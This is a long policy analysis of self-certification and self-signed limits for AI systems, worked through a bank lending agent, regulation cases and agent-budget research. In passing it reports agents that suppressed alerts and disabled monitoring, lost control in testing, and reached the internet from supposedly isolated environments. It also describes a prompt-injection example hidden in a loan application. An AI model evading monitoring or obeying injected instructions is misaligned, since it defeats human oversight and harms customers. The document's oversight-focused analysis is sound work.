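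Providers also judge for themselves whether a system on the list is high-risk. A system that only performs a narrow task or does preparatory work for a decision may be exempt. A provider that relies on this exemption must document its reasoning and register the system, and authorities can ask to see the assessment. The bank cannot use the exemption because its agent profiles people, and the Act always treats listed systems that do so as high-risk.

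Before using the agent, the bank must also carry out a deployer's assessment of how the agent could affect applicants' fundamental rights, and report the results to the authority. The AI Office is to provide a questionnaire for this, possibly as an automated tool.

### A self-certified emotion-recognition system

*Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2026) describes a full cycle of self-certification for one system. The system comes from RIOT, an art installation in which a webcam films a visitor's face and the story on the screen changes with the visitor's emotions. The software classifies each face as angry, fearful, calm or surprised. Nobody maintained the original software any more, so the researchers rebuilt it and assessed it with a catalogue of questions from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. They assessed two of the catalogue's six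 dimensions, reliability and fairness, and lacked time to assess others that also carried medium risk.

The rebuilt model picked the correct emotion out of four about 54% of the time, against 25% for guessing. Further tests showed that it gave its answers a probability of only about 27%, so it was barely telling the emotions apart. The accuracy figures in the documentation did not show this. A provider that only reviewed its own documents, which is much of what Annex VI requires, could miss the same fault.

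The researchers then built a larger network, added photographs and used software to label each face by apparent gender, race and age so they could compare groups. Accuracy rose to 68%, above their minimum of 60%, and average confidence rose to 79%. They concluded that the system met the catalogue's criteria on both dimensions.

An outside assessor might have objected that the system was right for only 46% of people over 70, compared with more than 68% of younger people. The researchers reported this as a known limitation, explaining that they could find no more photographs of old people and that the installation was not mainly for that age group. They still judged the gaps between groups acceptable. The model was also overconfident if its 79% confidence and 68% accuracy were measured on the same images, but the researchers counted the higher confidence only as an improvement. They published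 their code and results, so readers can dispute these choices, whereas a company's technical documentation usually goes only to the authorities.

The result did not establish legal conformity. The Fraunhofer catalogue is not a harmonised standard, so following it gives no presumption of conformity, and filling it in is not the procedure that the Act requires. According to the mapping by Jacobs and colleagues, emotion recognition also counts as biometrics, so without harmonised standards the provider would have needed a notified body. The bank does not need one and could use such a catalogue to prepare for internal control.

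The exercise did improve the system, because the researchers controlled the code and could correct faults that they had only been able to list when they assessed the abandoned software.

### Self-signed behaviour certificates

A company can also sign a file that controls what its agent may do, rather than one that describes the agent. *A2AS* (Neelou, Novikov and colleagues, 2025), which security specialists from AWS, Google, Meta and JPMorganChase helped write, proposes "behaviour certificates" for AI agents. Each certificate lists the tools, files and other resources that an agent may use. The developer can supply the certificate with the agent, or the organisation that uses the agent can inspect and approve it, then sign a certificate itself. Software loads the certificate alongside the agent and enforces it while the agent runs.

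The bank's certificate could let the agent read credit files and issue decisions but not edit customer records. If a fraudster hid an instruction in a loan application telling the agent to change another customer's account number, the software would block the change even if the model tried to make it.

When a bank signs a certificate that limits its own AI agent, self-signing does less harm than in a declaration, because the certificate restricts the agent whether or not anyone believes it. The bank also has its own reasons to keep the agent within limits. Outsiders gain less, because a supervisor would have to confirm that the bank loads this certificate and not a looser one. The certificate also covers only what the agent is permitted to do, not how well it decides, so an agent allowed to refuse loans may refuse the wrong people. A company could sign its own spending budget in the same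 way, and the software would enforce whatever figure it chose.

Neelou and colleagues acknowledge that a badly configured certificate can create a false sense of security. They compare A2AS to HTTPS, but HTTPS normally relies on outside issuers, and browsers warn visitors when a site signs its own certificate. The proposal leaves the format of behaviour certificates to further research and reports no experiments with them.

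### The White House accord

The largest US developers have promised a mixture of self-checking and outside auditing. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on AI safety. It is voluntary, although Trump called it "morally binding", according to WBOI's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four layers of control:

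- Each company monitors its models' abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity, and ensures that they do not break into technical systems.
- An internal team confirms that this monitoring works.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same thing.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

On 3 December the companies agreed on dates with the government. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that by 31 December 2026 they are to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce how they intend to introduce the controls. They committed to having minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and will aim for the board committee to meet by then to review compliance.

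The deadline for hiring the auditor falls a month before the deadline for the standards. The auditor might use that month to improve the standards, but the company writes them and chooses the auditor. Under the four layers, the auditor reports to the board, with no duty to publish anything or inform the government. The signatories also agreed to meet to establish common standards. Until those standards exist, two companies could both report full compliance after checking quite different things.

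Some signatories were already taking several of these steps, and the accord says that turning the steps into law may make sense over time. Alex Pascal, director of the Berkman Klein Center, an internet policy research centre, told reporters that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. The accord could still help with liability, because a company can face legal action for falsely claiming in public to have these controls.

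### Knowledge, speed and cost

The first argument for self-certification is that companies know their own systems better than outside assessors do. The bank's engineers know which data they trained the agent on, which tests it failed and which faults they corrected last week. An outside assessor has to learn all this from them. The bank can also act faster. If it finds on Monday that the agent misreads payslips from one employer, it can correct the fault, rerun its tests and sign any new declaration the change requires on Tuesday. If it had to wait ten working days for an outside assessor, the fault would stay in place for two weeks.

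The argument for self-certification is strongest for systems that can do little harm. Suppose 10,000 shops in a country each use a chatbot that recommends shoes. If an outside check took only one day per shop, the country would need about 45 full-time assessors for a year to prevent a few bad purchases. The AI Act requires no conformity assessment for such systems.

Self-certification is much weaker where the harm falls on other people. The manager who signs the declaration usually wants the agent to launch. The Act requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively, and a manager who is behind schedule may decide that an employee who reviews 900 refusals an hour meets this requirement. The manager may sincerely believe this optimistic reading, and no outsider has to agree with it before the agent goes into service.

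Companies can also make honest mistakes about facts within their control. In 2026 some leading AI labs discovered that test environments they had described as isolated gave their models a route to the internet. An outsider who tried to reach the internet from inside one of these environments might have found the route before a model did.

### Energy Star's gas-powered alarm clock

Energy Star is the US government's label for energy-efficient products. For many years, manufacturers could get the label for most products by reporting their own energy figures. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, tested the system with four fictitious companies and published the results in March 2010.

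The GAO submitted 20 invented products and obtained the label for 15. The programme rejected two and did not respond on the other three. One of the labelled products was an alarm clock the size of a small generator that ran on petrol. Officials said the energy figures were plausible, so probably nobody had read the description. Another was a room air cleaner whose picture showed a space heater with a feather duster attached. Real companies contacted two of the GAO's fictitious companies to buy their products, having found them on the government's list of partners.

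The controls worked in two cases where the programme required verification by a particular independent firm. In another case, the GAO bypassed a safety requirement just by certifying that its product met it.

The test showed that a fraudster could easily get the label, but it did not measure how many real manufacturers had lied. The agencies in charge replied that 98% of the products tested in a review the year before had met the requirements. Both results can be true, because established manufacturers had reputations to lose and competitors who might test their products, while the GAO's companies had neither. A new, unknown AI supplier is more like the GAO's companies.

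From 2011 the programme required tests in recognised laboratories and a review by an independent certifier. Certifiers also retest a sample of products each year. Manufacturers can still use their own laboratories if a certifier supervises or watches the tests. An AI provider could run its own tests under similar conditions, so that testing would still benefit from its knowledge of the system.

False figures could also get through in machine-readable declarations. Software would have accepted the clock's energy figures as readily as the officials did, because they were in the right fields and within the expected range.

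### Boeing's authorised representatives

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, lets some employees of aircraft manufacturers approve parts of a design on its behalf. This is delegation rather than self-certification, because those employees act for the FAA, which issues the final certificate. But Boeing employs the people who do this work on Boeing aircraft, so the arrangement is still an example of a company checking itself with official authority.

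Boeing's 737 MAX had flight-control software, called MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The US House transportation committee investigated and found in 2020 that, in a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly, and had judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Several Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about the test but did not report it to the agency.

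The company therefore had the knowledge that supporters of self-certification rely on, but that knowledge did not reach the regulator. Workplace pressure may be part of the reason. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who responded said they had perceived potential "undue pressure".

Congress kept delegation because the FAA could not have hired enough engineers to replace it. But a December 2020 law required the FAA to approve the individual representatives and introduced penalties for managers who interfere with them. The bank could similarly protect whoever signs its declaration by giving them the right to take doubts straight to the supervisor and banning their dismissal for doing so.

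### Liability, spot checks and penalties

A declaration deserves more trust if signing a false one is expensive. Under the AI Act, the bank can be fined if its agent fails the requirements, even if it believed its own declaration. The size of the fine depends partly on whether the failure was intentional or negligent, up to a maximum of 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum for giving an authority misleading answers is lower, at 7.5 million euros or 1%.

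Suppose the bank knows that its agent wrongly refuses too many women, and that correcting it would cost 300,000 euros. If authorities recognised the fault in every check and fined the bank 15 million euros, a 2% chance of a check would make correcting the agent cheaper. If the usual fine were 1.5 million euros, the chance would have to be 20%. That would mean checking 80 of the country's 400 lenders each year, which would take fewer than four full-time assessors at ten working days per check.

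Small lenders would need more frequent checks because their fines are capped at the lower of the two maximums. The 2026 amendment extended this lower cap to small mid-caps, which are somewhat larger companies. A lender with a turnover of 20 million euros could be fined at most 600,000 euros, so the same correction would be worth its cost only if the chance of a check were at least 50%.

Authorities have the powers they need for such checks. EU law on market surveillance lets them inspect without notice and obtain products under a false identity. For a lending agent, the nearest equivalent would be submitting invented loan applications. The Council of the EU's text gives the AI Office powers over AI systems that run on a general-purpose model from the same company. Its officials can enter premises, copy records and question staff, and a company that resists can be charged up to 5% of its average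 daily turnover for each day it does so. National financial supervisors remain responsible for banks' own lending systems.

In the United States, self-certification gets much of its force from laws against deception. A company that makes a false statement to obtain government money can owe three times the government's loss under the False Claims Act. An employee who sues on the government's behalf can keep 15 to 30% of the money recovered, which gives insiders a reason to expose a false declaration. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, mostly in compensation, to settle a charge that it had conspired to defraud the Federal Aviation Administration. Prosecutors said two of its pilots had misled the agency about MCAS, the flight-control software on the 737 MAX. A judge dismissed the charge in November 2025, after a further settlement.

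California is now trying to apply laws of this kind to an AI developer's statements about safety. On 16 November 2026 its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. He alleges that OpenAI's promises about safety and security were deceptive and that it knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards. His office called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had chosen to test the models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

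Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta also cites OpenAI's disclosure that agents inside the company were able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. If that could happen to the bank's agent, the bank might sign an incomplete log in good faith. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major lab has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since the attack. No court has ruled on the claims.

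California wants a judge to order changes in OpenAI's practices, make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and fine each defendant $2,500 per violation. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the complaint refers to more than 80 incidents in which OpenAI lost control of agents during testing. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalty would be $200,000 per defendant. That would hardly deter a company of OpenAI's size, so the court orders would matter far more.

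OpenAI itself reported those incidents to the attorney general's office. If companies learn that candid reports become evidence against them, they may look less hard for faults or describe them more vaguely. The EU partly addresses this by telling authorities that set fines to consider whether the company reported the breach itself. A stronger rule would reduce the fine by a fixed share for any fault a company reports before an inspector finds it, but give no reduction for a fault it knew about when it signed.

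It is also harder to hold a company liable for a vague declaration than for a precise one. A court would struggle to decide whether a statement that a lab "takes safety seriously" is false. If the lab signs a statement that no machine in a test environment can reach the internet, an inspector can find out in an afternoon whether that is true. The bank's declaration would carry more weight if it gave the rate of wrongful refusals for men and women, the number of cases tested and the date of the test, because a supervisor could repeat the test and compare the results.

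## Resource limits signed by the party they bind

A resource limit is one of the most precise statements a company can sign. If a bank signs a limit of 200,000 euros a day on its agents' spending, anyone with its payment records can check whether it kept to that limit. But the bank also chooses the limit, counts the spending, decides which agents are covered and can sign a different limit the next day. Its signature shows who set the limit, which may still restrain the bank very little.

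### Writing a limit as a contract

*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) proposes a file that specifies an agent's task and the resources it may use. It starts with an engineering team whose two agents asked each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a $47,000 bill. The system had no budget or stopping condition.

Ye and Tan write a contract as C = (I, O, S, R, T, Φ, Ψ). The right-hand column shows how the bank might fill in the seven parts.

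| Part | Contents | At the bank |
|---|---|---|
| I | Acceptable inputs | A complete loan application |
| O | Form and minimum quality of the output | A decision with reasons |
| S | Tools and skills the agent may use | Reading credit files, issuing decisions |
| R | A budget for each resource | 200,000 euros in loans, 5 million tokens |
| T | Start time and duration | Midnight, 24 hours |
| Φ | Weighted conditions for success | The agent has decided every application |
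| Ψ | Conditions that end the contract | A budget runs out, time expires, someone cancels, or a serious error occurs |

If b_i is the budget for resource i and c_i(t) is the amount used by time t, the contract requires c_i(t) ≤ b_i for every resource. Running out of any one resource ends the contract. If long documents use up the 5 million tokens by noon, the agent stops, even if it has lent only 60,000 euros.

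An agent may pass work to sub-agents, each with its own contract. Ye and Tan require the sub-agents' budgets to add up to no more than the parent's (ΣR_i ≤ R_parent), and call this a conservation law. They suggest holding back 10 to 15% as a reserve. With a 10% reserve, the bank's agent could give three sub-agents 60,000 euros each, and any unspent money would return to a shared pool.

None of the seven parts names the person or organisation that approved the contract. A signature would have to cover the whole file and identify the signer separately.

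### Metering and enforcement

The simplest way to enforce a limit is to tell the agent how much of its budget it has left. Ye and Tan call this soft enforcement, and it is unreliable because language models often exceed a tight budget that appears only in their instructions. Hard enforcement uses software outside the agent to count what the agent has used after each action and stop it at the limit.

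*Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) tested a different kind of rule, which required airline service agents to get a customer's explicit "yes" before changing a booking. Simulated customers pressed the agents to skip that step. When the rule was only in its instructions, an agent running on GPT-4.1 made unconfirmed changes in 13 of 50 tasks. When software withheld the booking tools until the customer said "yes", the agent made none. As Sikaroudi points out, the second result follows from the design, since the same test for a "yes" both released the tools and scored the outcome, so the first result is the informative one.

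Hard enforcement can also let an agent exceed its limit. Software gets the token count only after the model has finished answering, so it can stop the next call but not the current one. If the bank's agent has used 4.9 million tokens and its next call takes 300,000, it ends the day at 5.2 million.

*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) closes this gap by reserving the highest likely cost before each call and refunding the difference afterwards. This leaves part of the budget idle, because the default estimate reserves four to six times the actual cost. A loan limit is easier to enforce than a token limit because the bank knows the amount of a loan before approving it, so its software can block a loan that would take the day's total over 200,000 euros.

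### Four experiments with Agent Contracts

Ye and Tan tested their contracts on Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite, which newer models have since replaced.

In the first experiment, one agent wrote code for 70 programming problems and a second agent reviewed it. Under a contract, each pair had a budget of 50,000 tokens and at most three rounds of revision. Without one, the pairs had no token limit and up to six rounds. The contracts cut average token use by 90%, from 34,606 to 3,461, and reduced its variance by a factor of 525. The pairs solved 37 problems with contracts and 42 without. That difference was not statistically significant, but 70 problems are too few to rule out a real loss of quality.

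The second experiment tested the conservation law. A researcher, an analyst and a report writer worked on 50 topics with a joint budget of 100,000 tokens, and the researcher could make at most six web searches. The law held for the budgets assigned to the sub-agents, which never added up to more than the total. But one agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens used 56,000, or 40% more, before the software stopped it. Report quality varied much less under contract, though mainly because one team without a contract failed completely.

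The third experiment gave a model 50 logic puzzles under three settings, and it solved fewer under tighter limits. It solved 70% with no extended reasoning and 30 seconds per puzzle, 76% with a little reasoning and 60 seconds, and 86% with more reasoning and 90 seconds. At the tightest setting, the model ran out of time on 26% of the puzzles, which probably explains most of its failures.

In the fourth, agents wrote urgent public messages for 24 crisis scenarios. Those whose contracts set a quality target and capped revisions used 23% fewer tokens, with no significant difference in quality. One agent without a contract kept evaluating its own draft and never submitted anything.

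Together, the experiments show that limits help an operator who wants them to work. Ye and Tan set the limits, measured the usage themselves and had no reason to cheat, so the results don't show how a company would behave if the limit cost it money.

### A catalogue of 63 budget overruns

Limits also fail when operators want them to work. Khan searched the public issue trackers of 21 open-source projects for building agents, each with at least 1,000 stars, GitHub's measure of popularity, using terms such as "budget", "runaway" and "infinite loop". Of 167 candidate reports, Khan kept 110: 63 confirmed overruns from 2023 to 2026, 28 cases in which a project's maintainers acknowledged that a budget control was missing or broken, 14 requests for such a control and 5 borderline cases.

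Khan groups all 110 reports by cause:

| Cause | Reports | Projects affected |
|---|---|---|
| Agent keeps retrying a failed step | 27 | 12 |
| Software reports costs wrongly or not at all | 22 | 9 |
| Agent resends an ever longer history | 13 | 7 |
| Stored data multiplies the cost | 13 | 5 |
| No budget control exists | 12 | 6 |
| Work spreads to several sub-agents | 11 | 6 |
| Software silently ignores a setting | 6 | 3 |
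| Images and other media inflate the cost | 6 | 2 |

A second person classified the reports independently. The two classifiers agreed closely on whether a report described a fixed bug, an unfixed bug, a maintainer's statement or a feature request (kappa 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more than chance). They agreed less on causes (kappa 0.44), so the counts in the table are rough.

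The losses are mostly modest. One user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, spent $235 in four days, and the largest single reported loss was about 2,000 euros. Maintainers often fixed a fault within a day or two, but Khan found no case in which they fixed it before a user had lost money.

The catalogue can't show how common overruns are, because Khan looked for projects that had them. It also leaves out commercial products whose issue trackers are private. Still, the people in it were paying their own bills and wanted the limits to hold. A supervisor reading a bank's signed limit has to allow for the same accidents, and for the possibility that the bank prefers a loose limit.

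### Limits too high to bind

Suppose the agent normally lends 150,000 euros a day and the bank signs a limit of 2 million. The signature is valid and the bank stays within the limit, but a faulty agent could lend thirteen times the usual amount before anything stopped it. Nobody notices a limit that is too high until something goes wrong, whereas one that is too low gets noticed at once because good customers have to wait.

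This can happen without bad intentions. In the code-writing experiment, agent pairs with a budget of 50,000 tokens used 3,461 on average, and the small spread in the results implies that none came near the limit, so it never stopped a pair. The savings must have come from the cap on rounds and from telling the agents to watch their budget.

A limit can also be tight but set in the wrong unit. Khan ran a retry loop under three common agent frameworks whose controls count steps or turns. With a model that gives long answers, each permitted step cost so much that spending reached almost 14 times the intended dollar cap. A verifier can't judge a limit without seeing the agent's normal use next to it, in the unit that matters.

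### When the signer runs the meter

If a meter misses some spending, any limit looks safe. The 22 reports of missing or wrong cost figures are the clearest group in Khan's catalogue, because the two classifiers agreed best on that cause. Even Khan's own budget software caps only the spending that the model's supplier reports. The supplier may never send the final count if a user cancels an answer halfway. In one report, the component that monitored an agent used up to 2 million tokens in a single call, so monitoring made up a large part of the bill.

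Signing the meter's output doesn't solve this. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) describes a protocol in which agents carry signed permission files and can add a signed record of a task's cost when they finish it, such as 3 cents and 1,200 tokens. By default, the agent reports the cost itself, and Prakash acknowledges that a dishonest agent can misstate it. The party that delegated the task can check and countersign the record, or an outside verifier can attest it, but both steps are optional.

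*AESP* (Wang, 2026) describes a protocol for agents that spend money, in which a separate program holds the limits, the running totals and the signing keys, and the agent can only send it requests. The program checks the budget and reserves the amount in a single step, then signs the payment. This works only if the agent has no other way to reach the keys. The protocol protects a bank from its own agent, but the bank installed the program and could replace it, so the supervisor is not protected from the bank.

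To check a resource limit, an outsider needs a meter that doesn't belong to the party bound by the limit. The bank's payment system comes close, because other banks hold matching records of the money they received. For tokens, the model supplier's invoice would work, though it may arrive a month late.

### Limits on one agent or one file

Each of Prakash's permission files states a budget, which is a ceiling for that file. The software that checks the file confirms that the budget isn't negative but doesn't add up what the agent has already spent. Prakash leaves that to the system that runs the agents.

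The protocol also favours files that expire in under an hour, which is good practice if a thief might copy one. But if the bank's system issued a new file every hour, each with a ceiling of 200,000 euros, the 24 valid files issued in a day would permit 4.8 million euros in loans.

Other gaps come from how a limit defines its total. If the bank's limit restarts at midnight, the agent can lend 200,000 euros at 23:59 and another 200,000 two minutes later. Wang avoids this with a rolling 24-hour total. But Wang's limits apply to each currency separately, so an agent with a limit of 200,000 euros and another of 200,000 dollars can spend both. An agent may also have several policies, and Wang's software approves a payment if any of them allows it, so an old, generous policy that nobody withdrew would override a new, strict one.

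A signed limit should state which agents and currencies it adds together, and over what period. "200,000 euros a day across all lending agents, in any currency, over any 24 hours" is much less ambiguous than "200,000 euros a day".

### Splitting a limit among sub-agents

Suppose the bank's agent has a signed limit of 200,000 euros and hands its work to three sub-agents, signing a limit of 100,000 euros for each. Prakash's protocol requires that no file grants more than the file above it. Each sub-agent's limit meets this requirement, but together the three can lend 300,000 euros.

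No signature is false, and a verifier that sees one sub-agent's file can't detect the problem, because the other two limits are in different files. The gap grows with every level of delegation. If each sub-agent passes its full 100,000-euro limit to three more, those nine agents can lend 900,000 euros. The protocol's default allows three levels of delegation, and at the third, 27 agents can lend 2.7 million euros.

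Ye and Tan's conservation law prevents this by checking the sum:

| Request | Parent's budget before | Check on each file | Check on the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sub-agent, 100,000 | 200,000 | Pass | Pass, 100,000 left |
| Second sub-agent, 100,000 | 100,000 | Pass | Pass, nothing left |
| Third sub-agent, 100,000 | 0 | Pass | Fail |

To apply the limit, somebody must keep the parent's balance in one place and subtract each sub-agent's share before signing that sub-agent's file. Wang's protocol does this and also charges every payment by a sub-agent to the parent's budget.

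Even a central balance can fail if several agents check it at once. Khan gave three sub-agents a shared budget of 60 units, and each needed 23. In all 30 trials, the three checked the balance before any of them had recorded its spending, so together they spent 69. The trials were nearly identical, so they show that the fault exists but not how often it would occur elsewhere. An ordinary lock, which makes each agent wait until the previous one has reserved its share, removed the problem. Khan's own remedy is a programming type that can't be copied, so the compiler rejects a program that uses the same budget twice.

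The arithmetic needs checking as well. Sikaroudi's library also divides budgets between agents, and version 0.0.3 accepted negative amounts. An agent with 200,000 euros could give a sub-agent minus 100,000 and have 300,000 left. Checking only the sum would miss a similar problem, because limits of 150,000, 150,000 and minus 100,000 add up to 200,000 but allow 300,000 in loans. Version 0.0.3 also let a run continue after its dollar budget had run out. Sikaroudi fixed both faults in version 0.0.4, which requires every amount to be finite and non-negative and stops a run once any budget reaches zero.

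### Limits changed after signing

The bank can sign a new limit as easily as a new log. If it signs a limit of 200,000 euros on Monday and one of 2 million on Tuesday, both files verify. A verifier has to know which is current, and someone could still present the looser file after the bank has tightened the limit again. If the day's total restarts with each new file, the bank could lend 200,000 euros in the morning, sign the same limit again and lend another 200,000 in the afternoon.

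Wang judges how serious a change is by its direction. Raising any spending limit requires the owner to confirm with a fingerprint or face scan, while adding a new payee requires an ordinary review. The program that signs payments accepts either change only with the owner's signature, so an agent can ask for a higher limit but can't grant itself one. Wang warns that an attacker could send dozens of requests in half an hour until the owner stops reading them. A freeze also doesn't recall payments that the program has already signed.

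These rules guard against the agent, but its owner can still raise the limit. To protect outsiders, the bank would have to number its limits, give each an expiry date and send every new one to the supervisor before it takes effect. The supervisor could then see, for example, that the bank had raised a limit tenfold the day before a lending campaign.

### Training-compute thresholds

Governments face the same problem with the most advanced models, because several laws use the amount of computation used in training to decide which developers must follow extra rules. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic calculations. California's 2025 law on advanced AI sets its threshold at 10^26. Developers may exceed these thresholds, but as with the bank's limit, they supply the number that determines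 whether the rule applies to them. In the EU, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will.

A developer can estimate the figure by multiplying the number of chips, the training time, each chip's top speed and the share of that speed it achieved. Suppose a developer runs 4,000 chips for 60 days, and each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second. The total is 8.3 × 10^24 operations at 40% of top speed, which is below the EU threshold, and 1.04 × 10^25 at 50%, which is above it. An outsider could count the chips and the days but would have to ask the developer for the percentage.

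The other common method uses the size of the model and its training text. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token of text. A model with 115 billion parameters trained on 12 trillion tokens would also need about 8.3 × 10^24 operations. Few developers of leading models now publish either their parameter or token counts.

People also disagree about what to count. The preamble to the AI Act includes computing power used to improve the model before release, such as by generating artificial training data and fine-tuning. If the developer in the example used 2 × 10^24 operations to generate data, its total would rise to 1.03 × 10^25 and the model would cross the threshold. Abandoned training runs are harder to classify, as is the computing power used to build an older model whose answers the new one learned from. The computing power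 a model uses while answering questions is not part of the training total, although it can make the model much more capable.

The Commission's 2025 guidelines accept any method that the developer believes is accurate to within 30%. A developer could therefore honestly report 8.3 × 10^24 for a model that really used 1.08 × 10^25. Some margin is unavoidable, but regulators could require developers to submit their calculations once an estimate comes within 30% of the threshold.

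Cloud companies could independently measure a developer's computing use, since they know how many chips it rented and for how long. But if the developer trained partly on its own chips and partly with two cloud companies, each cloud company would have an incomplete figure, as with the bank's three sub-agents. Somebody would have to collect the figures and add them up.

### A ceiling that the bound party cannot raise

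Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026), in *Resourced Authority*, propose a limit with two parts, one of which is out of the operator's reach. Their model concerns agents that affect a definable community, such as one that allocates a city's electricity. At regular intervals, verified members of the community contribute a special currency for or against letting the agent run. The computing power released for the next period is

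β = D × min(Γ, ρ).

D is the authorisation, either 1 or 0. ρ is the amount earned through community support, and Γ is a certified safety ceiling. The agent gets the smaller of ρ and Γ if D is 1, and nothing if D is 0.

The formula for support gives more weight to the number of backers than to their wealth. It adds up the square roots of the contributions on each side and squares the result. In the example from Chandra and colleagues, five supporters contribute 4 units each and one opponent contributes 36. The supporters' total is (2+2+2+2+2)² = 100 and the opponent's is 6² = 36, so net support is 64, although the opponent contributed more than all the supporters combined.

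To turn this into a limit, suppose an agent gets 100,000 tokens for each point of net support, up to 5 million. Suppose also that it needs 40 points to start and 20 to continue, and that it meets the model's other conditions, including a minimum level of support.

| Net support | Agent already running? | D | ρ | Tokens released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | No | 1 | 6.4 million | 5 million |
| 30 | Yes | 1 | 3 million | 3 million |
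| 30 | No | 0 | 3 million | None |

Support can never raise Γ. D also falls to 0 if the agent is outside its certified safe range, however popular it is. A certified ceiling therefore prevents two of the failures above, because the operator can't set the maximum too high or change it after signing. It doesn't fix a faulty meter or add up sub-agents' limits.

The voting part would suit the bank poorly. Chandra and colleagues limit their model to agents whose impact grows with the computing power they use and whose results somebody can reliably establish. A lending agent meets neither condition, because a wrongful refusal takes few tokens and is hard to establish. The model also assumes that every participant is a verified, distinct person, and it leaves open how to stop an agent from manipulating the people who vote on it.

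The ceiling works without the vote. The supervisor could sign a maximum of 500,000 euros a day, the bank could sign its own limit, and the software would apply the smaller number. A bank limit of 200,000 euros would therefore apply, but if the bank later signed 2 million, the agent would stop at 500,000. The bank could still adjust its limit every day without asking anyone, and the supervisor would have one number per bank to review. Financial supervisors already judge how much a bank can afford to lose.

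### Signed hardware licences

A certified ceiling is only as reliable as the software that enforces it, so Chandra and colleagues want to move enforcement into the chips. The authority would sign a licence specifying the model, budget, time window and conditions of use. A chip would check the signature itself, count what the model uses and stop when the budget or time runs out. A separate layer on the chip would hold Γ as a maximum that no licence could exceed. The chip could also produce signed evidence of which model ran and how much computing power it used, giving outsiders a measurement that the operator doesn't control.

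The budget must be in units that the hardware can measure, such as operations, tokens, running time or tool calls. A chip can't distinguish a loan of 8,000 euros from one of 80,000, so the bank's lending limit would still depend on its payment system. A chip also can't determine whether a decision caused harm. Chandra and colleagues assign that question to an audit or a court-like process with a right of appeal.

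Regulators can't rely on this technology yet. Chandra and colleagues describe its components as prototypes, and their own contribution is a mathematical model. Chips without these features would also remain in use for years after the first licensed ones went on sale.

Some suppliers already enforce limits on their own servers. Khan notes that Amazon's Bedrock service can cap a session's spending and cut off access when it reaches the cap. This control is stronger than a limit in the customer's own software because the customer's code can't bypass it. But it doesn't cover spending with other suppliers, and the customer normally chooses the cap, so the bank would still be signing its own limit.

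A licence that works without a network connection has the same drawback as AIGA's offline approvals, because the issuer can't easily withdraw it. If the bank received a seven-day licence on Monday and the supervisor found a serious fault on Tuesday, the chips would accept the licence until the following Monday or the budget ran out. A one-day licence would expire sooner after a fault was found, but the chips would also stop sooner in an outage.

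Chandra and colleagues point out that whoever holds the key that signs licences is the governing authority, regardless of the law. If the bank holds it, the chip will enforce any limit the bank chooses, up to Γ. If the chip maker holds it, one company can switch off its customers' systems, possibly under pressure from its own government. If a regulator holds it, anyone who stole it could issue licences for every chip that accepts it. The ceiling Γ would contain the damage only if a different key controlled it. The other possible keyholders that Chandra and colleagues list include an independent escrow agent and a group of stakeholder representatives who must sign together.

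### When a self-signed limit is enough

A self-signed limit works well if the signer would suffer most of the loss from setting it too high. This is true of many resource limits, so the usual objection to self-certification, that the harm falls on someone else, doesn't apply to them.

| Limit | Who loses if it is too high | Who should sign |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million tokens a day | The bank, which pays the bill | The bank |
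| 200,000 euros in loans a day | The bank, and borrowers who can't repay | The bank, under the supervisor's ceiling |
| 20 refusals an hour for each reviewer | Applicants whose files get too little attention | The supervisor sets the maximum, and the bank may choose a lower one |
| Computing power used to train an advanced model | Possibly the public | The developer reports, and an outsider checks the count |

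The third limit most needs an outside signature. Raising it from 20 to 60 would let the bank employ a third as many reviewers, and its accounts would not show the effect on applicants.

Even where the bank is the right signer, software outside the agent should enforce its limit. One balance should cover every agent and sub-agent, and the software should reserve money before an agent spends it. The file should state the period and currencies the limit covers. Khan's catalogue suggests that operators often get such details wrong even when they are paying the bill, so the bank should test the limit by setting it to 1,000 euros for an hour on a copy of the system and confirming that lending stops.

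## Splitting the signatures among several parties

A supervisor and a bank share control of the lending agent's daily limit when the supervisor signs a ceiling of 500,000 euros and the bank signs its own limit of 200,000. The other files about the agent could also have separate signers, so that each party vouches only for what it can check or has the authority to decide.

### The bank's files and their signers

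In one such design, a standards body signs the file format, the financial supervisor signs the thresholds and the trust list, a licensed certifier signs the assessment, and the bank signs its logs and any tighter limit. This design demands more than the EU AI Act, which lets the bank assess its own agent.

| File | Signer | Who can withdraw it | Who answers if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format for rules, certificates and logs | Standards body | Standards body | Standards body, which must correct it |
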